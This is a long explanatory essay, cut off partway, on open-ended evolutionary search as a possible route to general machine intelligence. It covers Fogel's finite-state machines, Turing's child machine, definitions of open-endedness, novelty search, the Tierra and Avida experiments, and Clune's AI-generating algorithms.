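# Open-ended evolution as a route to general machine intelligence, and how long it might take

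## Evolution, learning and three ways to evolve a machine intelligence

Open-ended evolution, as a route to machine intelligence, is the proposal that an evolutionary search run on computers could produce a general intelligence without people designing it piece by piece. The search would keep making changed copies of programs, keeping some and discarding others, while the problems facing the programs changed along with them. "Open-ended" means, roughly, that the process keeps producing things that are new and that an observer can still learn from. The precedent is natural evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone planning it.

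Here, general machine intelligence means a machine that can learn and do most of the intellectual work people do, including work nobody prepared it for. The computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, defines it more loosely as AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter, and declines to be more precise. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about risks from AI, defines it by how it gets results, as a system that figures out how to figure things out and then uses the answers to build powerful artifacts. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, objects to the word "general" because he thinks what people want from such a machine matches human capacities so closely that only something structured like a brain could provide it. If he is right, a search that reached intelligence by its own path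 might produce a very capable machine that still fails at many of the jobs people wanted it to do.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of machine intelligence arrives, so a single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Benson-Tilsen put a 3 to 10 per cent chance on arrival within the first 10 to 15 years and 40 to 45 per cent on the 45 or so years after that, with a median around 2075 and a long tail. He made this estimate before the current models existed and did not take it very seriously.

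### Variation, inheritance and selection

Evolution needs copies that resemble their parents (inheritance), small differences among the copies (variation), and a reason why certain copies leave more descendants than others (selection). Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, describe the computer version as a loop that makes varied offspring from the current population, evaluates them, selects the next population, and repeats until a stopping point. The variation operator is whatever makes the changed copies.

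Finite-state machines are a good small example because they are about as simple as a program can be. Lawrence Fogel began evolving them in the United States in the early 1960s. Each machine is in one of a few states, reads a symbol, writes a symbol, and moves to a state that depends on what it read. Fogel scored his machines on how well each symbol they wrote predicted the next one they would read.

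Suppose the input is 0 0 1 0 0 1, repeating without end, and the population is ten identical machines that try to predict the next symbol. Each has one state, A, and writes 0 whatever it reads, so it is right two times in three. Each machine then produces a copy with one random change. Fogel allowed five kinds: change an output symbol, redirect a move between states, add a state, delete a state, or change the starting state. One copy now writes 1 after reading a 1, and drops to one correct prediction in three. Another gains a state B, in which it would write 1 on reading a 0 and then return to A. No move leads to B yet, so its score stays at two in three.

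The algorithm ranks the twenty machines and keeps the best ten. This removes the copy with the bad output, but the copy with the unused extra state may well survive. Some generations later, a mutation changes one of that copy's descendants so that it goes to state B when it reads a 0 in state A. This machine writes 0 after the first 0, 1 after the second 0, and 0 after the 1. It is right every time, and its copies soon fill the population.

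Nobody worked out the answer, and the step that made it possible brought no gain at the time. The idle state was a stepping stone, meaning an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it. A stricter rule that kept only improvements would have discarded it.

### Turing's child machine and the field that followed

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a "genetical or evolutionary search" through combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion. W. Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, reproduces the passage. The report was not published until 1968 and had little influence.

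Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* considered how much work it would take to program a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. The first child machine would surely be poor, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing explicitly compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

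Turing expected this process to be faster than natural evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way of measuring advantages, and an intelligent experimenter could speed it up. The experimenter is also "not restricted to random mutations", since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing had taught one such machine a few things himself, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

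Three groups then built versions of evolutionary search more or less independently in the 1960s. Fogel wanted to create artificial intelligence. John Holland, at Michigan, wanted a general model of adaptation, and his genetic algorithms worked on populations of bit strings that exchanged segments as well as mutating. In Berlin, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel wanted to solve engineering problems. Their first evolution strategy had one parent and one child. They added small random amounts to every number describing the design and let the child replace the parent if it performed no worse, so changes that made no difference to performance were also kept. They soon found that the size of the random steps had to adapt during the search.

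The groups stayed largely apart until the early 1990s. At about that time, John Koza and others added genetic programming, in which the population consists of programs in an ordinary programming language and parents swap branches of code. Bäck and colleagues report that by 1997 optimisation was by far the largest use of all three older methods, including Fogel's. An optimiser needs an objective, a fixed measure that the search tries to raise, and it cannot improve further once it reaches the maximum, as with the machine that predicts 0 0 1 perfectly. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Parameter Optimization* (Bäck, Kononova and colleagues, 2023), a retrospect, still frames its main problem as minimising a given function, though the newer developments it covers include methods that look for solutions as different from one another as possible.

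### Outer search and inner learning

The perfect predictor has another limitation. On the repeating sequence 0 1 1 0 1 1, it predicts correctly one time in three, however long it runs, because its rules never change. Another program might keep a small table that records which symbol followed each pair of symbols, and predict that symbol when the pair recurs. This program makes a few mistakes at the start of either sequence and then none. It is an example of learning code, which improves through its own experience rather than only solving a fixed task.

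Evolution would find the table-keeper only if the scoring favoured learning. The fixed machine does better on one unchanging sequence because it skips the early mistakes. But if every machine gets a fresh sequence in every generation, memorised patterns become nearly worthless and quick learners score higher. An outer search then slowly shapes a learner, and inside that search, each learner does its own inner learning. Turing's scheme had the same two layers, with successive child machines as the outer search and each machine's education as the inner learning.

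Zador makes a similar point about animals. A species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth will displace one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, if the adults are equally good. But a fruit-eating animal cannot be born knowing where the local groves are. Where conditions change within a lifetime, a mixture of instinct and learning can work better than instinct alone.

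The human genome is too small to hold what an adult knows, or even a list of the brain's connections. By Zador's figures, the genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, which can store roughly 1 GB at most. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over a thousand connections each, or some 10¹⁴ connections in all. Specifying where each one goes takes about 37 bits, for a total of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, and Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, count only the cortex and get a shortfall of five to six orders of magnitude. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome could store the full list of their connections many times over. The genome of an animal with a large brain must therefore encode rules for growing a network, and experience fills in much of the rest.

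Researchers disagree about whether evolution found only a compact, general learning rule, leaving everything else to be learned in childhood, or also built in specific know-how. Zador thinks it built in know-how in most animals. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of a related species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Rats are born with the tendency to form a map of the space around them, although each rat has to learn the particular map. The dispute affects estimates of how hard it would be to evolve a machine version, because a general learning rule might be easier to find than a large stock of specific know-how built up over hundreds of millions of years.

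Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" can encode a skill. They trained a network of about 600,000 connections to read handwritten digits, alternating with a second network, 322 times smaller, that learned to generate the first one's connections. With no further training, the generated network read 94 per cent of digits correctly, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained network and 10 per cent for a random one, so a small genome can carry a skill. Whether it also helped with learning something new depended on the task and on which parts of the network it supplied. Networks that started from the digit genome learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than random ones. On a harder set of colour photographs, networks that started from a compressed genome had a head start but learned no faster. When the task changed from those photographs to pictures of house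 numbers, networks whose first one or two layers came from the photograph genome learned faster than networks with the same layers copied over directly, but networks whose last two layers came from the genome did worse than those with a random start. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections by small calculated corrections, rather than by mutation and selection.

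*Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) describes a design closer to biology. An evolutionary search sets each connection's strength at "birth" and how readily it changes. The network then faces a series of trials with rewards, and between trials the rewards alter its connections. Evolution selects for networks that learn the task through these changes during their lifetimes.

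Nested searches need a lot of computation because the outer search typically gets only one score for each lifetime of inner learning. This reflects a limit Turing noticed, that a pupil taught by reward and punishment cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments delivered. Evolution made up for this limit through the number of individuals, which Zador estimates at countless quadrillions.

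Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The digit-reading network uses about 1.3 million FLOP to read one digit, with one multiplication and one addition for each connection. Training takes roughly three times as many per example, so twenty passes through 60,000 examples take about 5 × 10¹² FLOP. An outer search that trained a thousand such networks in each of a thousand generations would need a million times that, or 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The networks within a generation can train at the same time on separate machines, but the generations have to run one after another. The time they take is called serial time, and extra machines do little to shorten it.

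### Three routes and the alternative

Three quite different projects go by the name "evolutionary", and an estimate made for one is often useless for another.

The most literal way is to replay natural evolution in a simulated world. The simulation starts with physical rules and some simple things that copy themselves, and the search must find everything else, including nervous systems and learning. Benson-Tilsen calls the case for this the "big evolution" argument, which he takes from Carl Shulman and a report by Ajeya Cotra. According to the argument, with enough computation, somebody could eventually run an evolutionary process big enough to find general intelligence. He broadly agrees, but doubts that it will happen soon. If people tried it, he would expect basically nothing to happen, with the simulated creatures never getting far beyond whatever the programmers built in. More detailed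 physics might help but would need still more computation, and the shortcuts that make a simulation feasible may also block the directions evolution would have taken. He adds that evolution seems to need a great deal of serial time. This is one sceptic's expectation rather than an experimental result, but anyone estimating the resources needed for a replay has to address it.

A less literal approach than replaying evolution is to evolve learning algorithms, together with the environments that train them, from simple parts. People supply the parts, such as artificial neurons and a way of varying them, and the search must find the network's architecture, its learning rule, and a supply of tasks worth learning. Clune calls a process that does all this by itself an AI-generating algorithm. It would take less computation than a replay because it skips chemistry, cells and bodies, but nobody knows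 how much less. Clune calls the computation behind natural evolution "unfathomable" and says that how to abstract what made evolution succeed is an open scientific question. Benson-Tilsen gives a reason for caution in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later exchange with Abram Demski. He says evolution searched along many dimensions at once and selected designs by how well a strong mind could grow from them over a lifetime of experience. An artificial search with narrower variation or a cruder test might miss the ideas that evolution found.

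The third project is to evolve code with a language model as the variation operator. The search starts with working programs, a test of how well they perform, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing and software, and it must find better programs. Fogel's procedure picked one of five changes at random, whereas a language model can use a program's code and its failures to propose a repair. The model does nearly the same job as Turing's experimenter, diagnosing faults and suggesting changes. This wastes far fewer candidates, and such searches already run on ordinary hardware. However, the resources behind a result also include the model's training and the centuries of human work that produced its training text. A good result is therefore weak evidence that a search starting from simple parts would make progress with similar resources.

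All three differ from the approach behind today's leading systems, in which researchers choose the network, the learning rule and most of the data, then train ever larger models to find the connection strengths. *The Genomic Code* (2024) contrasts a new machine-learning model, which starts from random connection strengths, with a new animal, which inherits a compressed model that evolution has already fitted. Benson-Tilsen grants that general methods that exploit computation have beaten hand-coded knowledge, but points out that somebody still has to invent those methods. The evolutionary projects would leave some of that invention to the search, a great deal of it in a replay of natural evolution and much less when a language model edits code. Better language models directly help the evolution of code, while a replay gains little directly from them beyond the cheaper hardware built to train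 them.

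## What makes a search open-ended, and whether any program has been

Replaying evolution, or evolving learners from simple parts, would require a search that keeps producing new things long after Fogel's sequence predictor would have stopped improving. Researchers have argued for decades about how to define this property. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, gives an unusually exact definition.

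### Novelty and learnability

The definition involves a system and an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be organisms, programs, aircraft designs or scientific papers. The observer keeps a statistical model of the sequence and updates it with each new artifact. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far the prediction misses. E[ ] means the average over whatever chance is at work in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

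- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Some invented losses show how the conditions fit together.

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The losses increase along each row (novelty) because artifacts further ahead are harder to predict from what the observer knows at that point. They decrease down each column (learnability) because a longer history makes the same artifact easier to predict. An easy artifact can appear along a row without breaking the novelty condition, as long as a harder one eventually follows.

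Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, yet each paper makes the later ones a little easier to anticipate. The student ignores the choice of font, and the definition allows for this through the loss, which covers only the features the observer cares to predict. The observer has to fix the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's artifacts, imagine better ones, and call the system open-ended because of those.

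Learnability in this form is very strict, since a single artifact that taught the observer nothing would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which more history only rarely makes a prediction worse. The novelty condition refers to an endless future, so they call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some limit on the observation period. Even this definition needs a loose reading, because in any finite sequence one artifact must be the hardest to predict, and nothing harder follows it.

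### Noise, Go, language models and life

A screen of random noise is not open-ended under this definition, although its unpredictability would qualify it under a definition based on surprise alone. The observer soon learns that every pixel is equally likely to take any value, and from then on no frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the screen to a new, arbitrarily chosen kind of noise, the novelty may continue, but the screen fails the learnability requirement because knowing the earlier kinds does not help the observer predict the next one.

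AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, improved by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for expert human players if the artifacts are its successive versions. It won with moves that professionals would rarely make. Professionals who studied its games played better afterwards, but it still went on to find strategies that beat them. Its search was limited to one game with rules people had invented, so it could not make discoveries in other fields, such as chemistry. A search can also meet both conditions without exploring all the strategies available to it. Other researchers found strategies that beat re-creations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and that were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

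A language model trained once on a fixed collection of text is an example of a system that is not open-ended. The model learned patterns in that text, so an observer able to model the same text would eventually learn them too, and the output would then stop becoming more surprising. Hughes and colleagues concede that this argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data, including records of its own interactions. It also weakens when the model has new material in its context and some outside check on what is valid. The argument therefore applies to a frozen model sampled on its own, and much less to a model inside a larger feedback loop.

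The definition has to get life on Earth right. A biologist who had seen only single cells would have predicted fish badly and birds worse, while one who had studied fish would have had a much better idea of amphibians. By that reasoning, life has met both conditions for a few billion years. But nobody has calculated the prediction losses, and we can only assume that life will keep meeting the novelty condition in the future. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, note that most scientists believe evolution is still creative because the same mechanisms are still at work. They also report the view of the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry that the major transitions, such as the joining of cells into organisms, could easily not have happened and may be over.

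Whether a search counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find every design new but learn nothing, while a student of aerospace engineering would be surprised and would learn. A far more knowledgeable alien would understand the designs but find none of them surprising. Similarly, an oracle that already knew perfect play in Go would never find a new version of a Go program novel, and an average player would stop learning from the program once its style became too strange to imitate. The observer's memory also matters. Someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles keeps finding new and learnable material until they begin to forget the earlier articles. An article on the chain rule, for example, makes little sense to a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is.

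The definition depends on the observer, but it isn't arbitrary, because once an observer is named, experiments can measure open-endedness, for instance by testing how well people predict a system's next products. Calling a program "open-ended" is therefore incomplete without naming an observer and a time span. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept surprising human observers for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

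### Counting kinds of novelty

The older definitions of open-endedness come mostly from artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) collect several rival definitions in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*. Some require a system to keep producing new adaptations to new challenges without end. In others, a system is open-ended if it never settles into a stable best state, or if its complexity can rise indefinitely. Soros, Adams and colleagues find no agreed way to measure any of these properties.

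At a workshop in York, researchers decided that there were several kinds of open-ended evolution and that one system could show more than one of them. Their list had two main headings, ongoing adaptive novelty and ongoing growth of complexity. Packard and colleagues later replaced it with four kinds of thing that a system might go on generating:

- interesting new entities and interactions;
- improvements in the capacity to evolve;
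- major transitions, in which groups of reproducing entities become single reproducing wholes;
- changes in meaning, as when the keywords that describe an industry shift over the years.

They admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective, and they disagreed on the best way to divide up the subject.

Mark Bedau, a philosopher, and Norman Packard tried to replace such judgments with measurement. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) tracks a system's components, such as its species, with three statistics. Diversity is the number of components present. Mean cumulative activity adds up how well each component has persisted over time, then averages the totals across all components present. New activity measures how much of this activity comes from components that have only recently become established. To separate adaptation from luck, the paper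 compares the system with a "shadow" copy in which selection is random. It then classifies systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. The fossil record fell into the unbounded class, but Echo, John Holland's model of interacting agents, did not.

Geb, Channon's simulated world of creatures with evolving neural networks, soon passed. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon applied the statistics to it and found unbounded activity. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built a series of deliberately simple models until one passed too. The models were so unimpressive that Maley concluded open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics capture. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, make the same complaint about Geb and similar programs: whatever the statistics indicated, an onlooker saw little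 more than creatures learning to chase one another or grow faster.

Maley's result is more damaging to the test because he set out to pass it with as little as possible. Activity statistics measure whether new components keep arriving and lasting, and a stream of minor variants can do both. Hughes's definition would exclude such a stream once the observer had learned the pattern of variation, but it requires someone to choose the observer, a choice Bedau's approach tried to avoid. A later study of patents by Bedau and others brought the two approaches closer together by counting a new industry cluster as interesting if a learning algorithm, running alongside the data, could detect it.

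### How an objective can mislead

Suppose a search has a definite goal, such as a robot that can get out of a maze. The obvious method is to reward robots for getting closer to the exit. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compared this with a method that ignored the exit. A small neural network controlled each simulated robot, and both methods used the same evolutionary algorithm, which started with simple networks and gradually added neurons and connections.

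The hard maze had dead ends that ran close to the goal. A robot that drove into one scored well, but its descendants had to end up much further from the goal before they could beat its score. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive, meaning that following the objective is unlikely to lead to a solution in reasonable time.

Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a robot for ending its run somewhere new. The novelty score of a robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

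ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on, and distance means the squared distance between final positions. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past results that were novel when they first appeared. Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, another that gets stuck there scores low, while a robot that reaches an unvisited part of the maze scores high, even if it has moved away from the goal.

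Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, using about 35,000 robot trials on average when it succeeded. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40 runs, with up to 250,000 trials in each, which was no better than choosing parents at random (4 of 40). In an easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both succeeded every time, but rewarding closeness took about three times as many trials (56,000 against 18,000). Novelty search also evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved for walking.

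This is because an objective rewards stepping stones only if they happen to resemble the finished product. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious the objective, the less useful its gradient is for guiding the search.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman applied this to human invention in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that a great achievement usually depends on earlier discoveries made for unrelated reasons, as electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes. Nobody could have identified those discoveries beforehand by how much they resembled the achievement. They conclude that people with distant goals do better to collect whatever is new and interesting and build on it. One of Stanley's favourite examples comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. One line of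 descent led to a convincing skull through ancestors that looked nothing like one. An algorithm given the skull as a fixed target typically produced poor matches after 30,000 generations.

The Picbreeder example is good evidence that aiming for a fixed target can prevent a search from finding it, but much weaker evidence that a search without a target will produce any particular result. Picbreeder's visitors had not set out to make a skull, and if they had started again they might never have made one. Anyone who hopes to get general intelligence from an open-ended search therefore needs some reason to think that such searches tend to produce it.

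### Wandering, and ways to limit it

Lehman and Stanley themselves tested the most obvious worry about novelty search, that a large space holds endless uninteresting novelty. They removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so a robot could drive out into an empty plain. Each slightly different heading then led to a new place and earned a reward, although it took no skill at getting through the maze. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and objective search in 2 of 100, which is not a statistically significant difference.

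Novelty search did about as well in the walled maze when the researchers recorded each robot's position 200 times during a run, which gave 400 numbers to compare instead of two. They think this is because the networks started simple, so the search found orderly behaviour before chaotic behaviour. Novelty search did worse in the open maze because new results there were easy to produce and irrelevant to the problem.

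The results of novelty search also depend on how the designer measures difference. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in separate parts of the maze looked the same, and novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. In a maze, it is easy to see that final position is a good thing to compare, but nobody knows which differences in behaviour matter for programs that might become intelligent. Novelty search therefore moves part of the designer's problem from choosing an objective to choosing a measure of difference.

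An archive discourages the search from returning to what it has already found. Many later algorithms also choose parents from the archive, so an unusual but useful find stays available even when its descendants fail. Quality-diversity algorithms, for instance, keep the best example found so far of each kind of behaviour. Archives take more memory and computing time as they grow, but their size can be limited. In the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley capped theirs at 250 entries, overwriting the oldest, and their search still solved the maze in all 40 runs.

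A minimal criterion is a requirement that an individual must meet before it can reproduce. The search does not rank the individuals that meet it. Natural selection works somewhat like this, since an animal that survives and breeds leaves descendants whether or not it is the best of its kind. In the open maze, a rule that stopped robots from reproducing once they had left the maze would keep the search from pursuing easy novelty outside but leave it free to explore inside.

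Hughes and colleagues report that in 2014 Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution. The first is the minimal criterion. Second, new individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion, as trees do for animals that eat leaves. Third, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with their world. Fourth, the system's encoding of individuals must not limit how complex they can become. A maze fails the second condition because a robot that solves it creates no new maze for its offspring. POET, a later system, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them.

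### Tierra

The best-known attempt to let a whole ecology evolve is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Its creatures are small programs that copy themselves within a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray gave them no task or score. They competed for memory and processor time, and once the memory was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper started killing creatures to make room. Variation came from copying errors, which flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

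Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only reproduce. The program found the marker patterns at its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a free block of memory, and copied itself there instruction by instruction.

Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions of a typical run. One flipped bit could turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A creature with this error measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much, so its offspring had no copying routine. These offspring could reproduce only near an ordinary creature, by running its copying routine. Tierra stopped creatures from writing to one another's memory but let them run one another's code. The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they were better competitors.

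Creatures of 79 instructions then evolved, some of them resistant to these parasites, and later a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. In other runs, hyper-parasites evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the location and size stored in the parasite's processor with its own, so that processor then copied the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Among them, creatures of 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, followed by cheaters that sat between two cooperating neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

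Ray had designed none of these ways of living, but parasitism depended on his decision to let any creature run any code in memory. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest creature had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, while the largest had more than 23,000 instructions.

Tierra satisfies part of what Soros and Stanley later asked for, since hosts made parasites possible and parasites made hyper-parasites possible, but the sequence did not go on indefinitely. Lehman and Stanley, reviewing later work, report that Tierra and systems like it all eventually struggle to produce anything new, and that innovation also appears to slow in PolyWorld, a simulated ecology whose creatures evolved flocking and foraging. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997), Bedau, Snyder and colleagues applied their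 activity statistics to Evita, a simpler relative of Tierra without parasites, and did not find the pattern seen in the fossil record. Russell Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's creatures and found no growth.

### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Like Tierra, it runs self-copying programs, but these organisms can also earn extra processor time by completing computational tasks. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that the researchers decide which tasks are available. This control makes Avida less like a wild ecology than Tierra, but much better for experiments.

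*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution could produce a function with many interdependent parts. Organisms were rewarded for performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, gives a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms had only one logical instruction, nand, which gives a 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise a 1. EQU needs at least five nand operations, combined with other instructions that move data around. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32, whereas performing either of the two easiest functions doubled it.

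Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor 50 instructions long, which could replicate but performed no logic operations. Runs lasted the equivalent of almost 16,000 ancestral generations. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

Lenski and colleagues could trace every ancestor of the successful organisms. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step in the line of descent, counting only generations in which offspring differed genetically from their parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Unlike Fogel's idle state, which did no harm, the 110th step destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the organism's fitness. The next mutation produced EQU. EQU depended on the harmful mutation, and disappeared when the researchers reversed it. Only two individuals ever carried the harmful mutation without EQU.

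The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions, which helps explain how evolution could reach the program in small steps, though someone who saw only the finished program might have thought that impossible. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough to get from the ancestor to EQU, but the actual routes took between 51 and 721 steps.

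Changing the rewards showed that EQU's evolution depended on rewarding simpler functions, though no particular one was essential. When one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50, even though these populations tried more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

Rewarding only the final goal thus failed in Avida, as it had in the hard maze, but different alternatives succeeded. In the maze, novelty search rewarded anything unfamiliar, while in Avida the researchers rewarded a progression of functions, each useful on its own. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck", and answered that evolutionary theory requires such useful intermediates. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of Darwin's account, but the objection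 still applies to evolving intelligence, because nobody can write down the corresponding list of rewards in advance.

Avida had a clear limit in this study from the start, because there were only nine functions to gain. Organisms in the closely studied lineage performed all nine from step 306 onwards. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* added parasites that attacked hosts through the functions the hosts performed. This made some functions dangerous as well as beneficial, but there were still only nine of them.

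### Why the novelty levelled off

Whether any program has been open-ended depends on the standard. AlphaGo, AdA and POET all meet the finite version of Hughes's definition, each within a narrow domain and for a limited time. Geb qualifies under Bedau's statistics. Stanley and colleagues could name no program in 2017 that came near a standard like the continuing inventiveness of life, and Soros and colleagues judged in 2024 that the problem was not close to being fully solved. The researchers disagree about what is missing.

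One suggestion is that the worlds and their populations have been too small. An Avida population of 3,600 is tiny compared with any bacterial colony. The best evidence on size comes from Geb, where Channon increased both the size of the world and the maximum number of neurons per creature. The complexity of the most complex individual kept rising, so the earlier limit was partly due to lack of room. But Packard and colleagues report that complexity rose only with the logarithm of world size or the neuron limit, whichever was smaller. If a tenfold enlargement adds one unit of complexity, adding ten units requires a ten-billion-fold enlargement. Since a longer world also holds more creatures, the experiment cannot separate the effect of space from that of population.

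Lack of time is an equally plausible explanation. Natural evolution has had billions of years, while Stanley and colleagues note that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days. A short run is a good explanation for a system that was still inventing when it was stopped, but it explains less about systems like Tierra, in which invention slowed while the program was still running. Results from the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU also suggest that more search of the same kind may achieve little, though these populations tried less than twice as many genotypes as the others, a very small increase to judge from.

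Hughes and colleagues think the set of possible tasks limits how long novelty can last. POET must level off once its agents can cross every terrain its encoding can describe. AdA did better with more tasks and also with a larger network, so Hughes and colleagues think sustaining novelty for longer would take both a richer world and a more capable learner. Many artificial-life researchers had earlier reached a similar view and called for more detailed, lifelike worlds. Steen Rasmussen and Paolo Sibani draw a related distinction between optimisation, which searches a space of fixed size, and expansion, in which evolution enlarges the space.

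A fixed task list describes Avida well but Tierra poorly, because Ray set no tasks. Tierra's creatures created new opportunities for one another for a while. But all they could do was get copied, and there were a limited number of ways to do that with a few dozen kinds of instruction in a small block of memory. A richer world might have kept the process going for longer, or might only have delayed the same outcome while using more computation.

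Stanley and colleagues suspect that the field is missing an idea. They think the usual account of evolution, based on competition and selection, explains organisms well in hindsight but does not explain how to program a process that keeps inventing. Such a process, in their view, could be simple and need not resemble an ecosystem. If they are right, larger computers would not be enough, and the necessary insight could come next year or not for a century. If the obstacle is mainly size, progress should come as computation gets cheaper, although Geb's logarithm suggests it would be very slow.

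## The argument that open-ended search can reach general intelligence

Whatever open-ended programs still lack, researchers who expect them to reach general intelligence point above all to natural evolution, which has already got there once. Clune turned this thought into a research programme in 2019. His case rests on five premises:

1. Evolution produced general intelligence without aiming at it.
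2. Researchers can separate whatever made this possible from the biology.
3. A machine version can be made cheap enough to run.
4. In machine learning, learned designs tend to replace hand-made ones.
5. People will struggle to find all the parts of an intelligent machine and fit them together by hand.

Premises 1 to 3 would show that open-ended search can reach general intelligence. Premises 4 and 5 support the bolder claim that it will do so before human designers do. Clune thinks this bolder claim is more likely than not to be true, with high uncertainty. Someone could accept the first claim and still expect human designers to succeed decades earlier.

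### AI-generating algorithms

An AI-generating algorithm would produce a general intelligence with as little human design as possible. Clune divides its work into three "pillars".

One is finding a network's architecture, meaning which artificial neurons it has and how they connect. Programs that search for architectures have existed for decades, and by 2019 some had found architectures that beat human designs on standard image recognition tests.

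Another is finding the learning rule. In some experiments, an outer search looks for starting connection strengths from which ordinary gradient descent can learn a new task quickly. In others, the outer search sets the connections of a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself, and then keeps them fixed. The network can then store what it learns only in its activity, so the search must in effect find a learning procedure. On simple tasks, these networks learned when to explore and when to use what they already knew.

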